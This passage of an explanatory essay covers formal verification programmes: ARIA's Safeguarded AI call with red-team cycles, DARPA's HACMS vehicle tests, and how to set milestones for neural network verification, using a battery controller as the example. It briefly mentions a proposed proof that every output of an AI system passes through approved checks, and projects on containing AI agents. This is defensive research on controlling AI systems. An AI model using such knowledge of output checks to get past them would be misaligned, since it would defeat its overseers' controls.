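ARIA's cybersecurity call comes closer to this. *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offers £20m for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, at about £2.5m to £3.5m per team over 10 to 15 months. Teams work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent red team spends one week trying to break it. In the last week, the team reviews the result and agrees its next target with ARIA.

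Applicants to ARIA have to state the exact properties they will prove, what attackers can do, and which software and assumptions remain outside the proof. They also have to say whether the proof is about the source code or the compiled program. They must publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can check what a team has established.

In one project suggested by ARIA, a team would prove that everything an AI system sends out, including text and commands to other software, passes through an approved series of checks. The proof would not show that the checks recognise harmful output, so it would still hold if a filter let through instructions for making a weapon. ARIA states this limit in advance, which makes it harder for anyone to present the result as a proof that the AI is safe.

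ARIA lists nine criteria for judging the projects, including how precise the specification is, how realistic the assumed threats are, the result of the attack and how likely adoption is. It does not assign weights or set a pass mark, so two competent judges could disagree about a component that survived every attack but that few companies wanted to use.

The focused attack also lasts only one week. The red team can watch the component being built, but it has to handle several teams at once. If it had a 50% chance of finding a flaw in that week, half of flawed components would pass. Repeated attacks on one component would give stronger evidence, but a red team that moves to a new target each cycle doesn't make them.

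ARIA has funded eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The first were due to start on 1 September 2026, so by early December they could have completed only one full cycle. The programme's page describes the projects' aims but doesn't report any results.

### HACMS: can hired attackers take over the vehicle?

ARIA's precedent is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led it. HACMS teams rebuilt the software of real vehicles, including a small quadcopter and a full-size helicopter, using formally verified components such as seL4. DARPA then had expert attackers try to break in.

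In one test on the helicopter, the attackers started with control of the camera's software and tried but failed to reach the flight controls. Ammann reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a SoTA Letters letter about the new programme, that the red teams could not break the verified flight-control software.

The proofs covered only selected components of the helicopter. The attackers already controlled the camera's software, which was unverified, but the verified kernel isolated it from the rest of the system. This is an efficient use of proof because a few thousand verified lines can limit the damage from a much larger amount of unverified code.

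Much else lay outside the proofs. They assumed that the hardware worked as described, and they did not protect against radio jamming. If an attacker sent false satellite-navigation signals, correct flight software could still steer the helicopter to the wrong place.

A test by attackers complements a proof because attackers don't have to respect the proof's assumptions. They can look for a missing requirement, an unverified driver or a wrongly configured device. Whether they take control of the system is also easier to understand than a count of theorems. But the result depends on how long they have, what access they start with and which methods the rules allow, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is secure.

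Such results lose value as attackers improve. ARIA cites a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had survived 27 years of expert scrutiny before Claude Mythos Preview found it. Human attackers' failure to break a vehicle in the 2010s is therefore weaker evidence today that its unverified parts are secure. Better attackers don't affect the proved properties, as long as the proofs' assumptions still hold.

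Two later DARPA programmes, which helped to fund VNN-COMP's organisers, extended the question to systems that learn. In Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, DARPA asked for evidence of safety during both design and operation. Researchers would combine proofs, tests and monitoring in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe, and update it as conditions changed. In ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), announced in 2022, DARPA asked for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, along with evidence that these systems can be trusted. In both programmes, proving a property of a network is one step towards assuring a larger system.

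### One milestone in two versions

A funder of neural network verification might set the milestone "verify 3,000 instances". α,β-CROWN already met it in VNN-COMP 2026 if counterexamples count towards the total.

Counting only proofs would not make the milestone much harder to reach. Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds for their small-radius ACAS Xu proof, using software from 2017. At that speed, a team could prove 3,000 similar properties in five hours. If some inputs were too difficult, the team could replace them or reduce the radius.

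A fuller milestone starts from a system that somebody uses. For example, a neural network might decide once a minute whether a 100 MWh battery should charge from the grid or discharge to it. The operator wants to keep the charge between 10% and 90%, because going outside that range damages the battery. The milestone could then read as follows.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The exact network in use at a named site, which must earn at least as much as the controller it replaced |
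| Property | The true charge always stays between 10% and 90%; the operator's safety engineer approves this wording before work begins |
| Assumptions | The charge starts in that range; the meter is wrong by at most 1 percentage point; power never exceeds 50 MW; the charge changes only when the network orders it |
| Checker | A program written by a different team accepts the proof certificates |
| Coverage | The assumptions hold for at least 95% of operating hours over six months |

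To prove the property, the team must turn it into conditions on the network. At 50 MW, the charge can change by at most 50/60 = 0.83 MWh in a minute, or 0.83 percentage points. If the meter shows more than 12%, the true charge is above 11%, so it will still be above 10% a minute later. The network therefore only has to avoid supplying electricity at readings of 12% or less. By the same reasoning, it must not take electricity at readings of 88% or more.

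A verifier can check each condition as one instance, letting the network's other inputs, such as price and demand, take any permitted value, so the milestone may need only two proofs. A simple count of proofs would then give it a score of 2, compared with 3,000 for the robustness proofs, even though it establishes something the battery's operator needs to know.

The other requirements matter too. Both proofs would hold for a network that never used the battery, but it would earn nothing. If the meter were off by 3 percentage points instead of 1, a reading of 12.5% could mean a true charge of 9.5%, and the guarantee would fail even though both proofs were correct.

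### What the fuller version costs

The two proofs might take minutes, but the milestone would take most of a year. The engineer has to approve the property, and the team has to fit a second meter to measure the first one's errors and collect six months of records to meet the coverage requirement. Faster verifiers and better AI can't shorten those six months. If the operator retrains the network, the team would have to repeat the proofs, but the approved property and most of the evidence about the battery would still apply.

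ARIA's budgets roughly indicate what work at this level costs. Its cybersecurity teams typically have two to four people, and ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle. The teams build new software as well as verifying it, so adding a proof to an existing controller should cost less, though it would still cost far more than five hours of computing.

The result is also harder to judge. An outsider can count 3,000 answers, but needs to know about batteries to decide whether the battery milestone is worth meeting. For example, the main danger might be overheating, which the property doesn't cover. The engineer who approves the wording works for the operator and may prefer a property that the current system already satisfies.

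Coverage can also mislead. A 95% requirement allows the assumptions to fail for up to 438 hours a year. If the meter is least accurate in hot weather, when the battery is under the most strain, the guarantee could be missing when it is most needed. The team should therefore report when the assumptions failed as well as how often.

A funder can remove some of this uncertainty by settling the disputed questions early. An independent battery expert could review the property in the third month, before the team knows whether it can prove it. The separate checker could accept or reject the certificates in the sixth month, and the funder could use the site's records to check the coverage requirement in the twelfth. The funder would then learn early if the project was failing. The funder could still use a fixed benchmark to compare verifiers from year to year, since results from a single battery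 are weak evidence of whether verifiers in general are improving.
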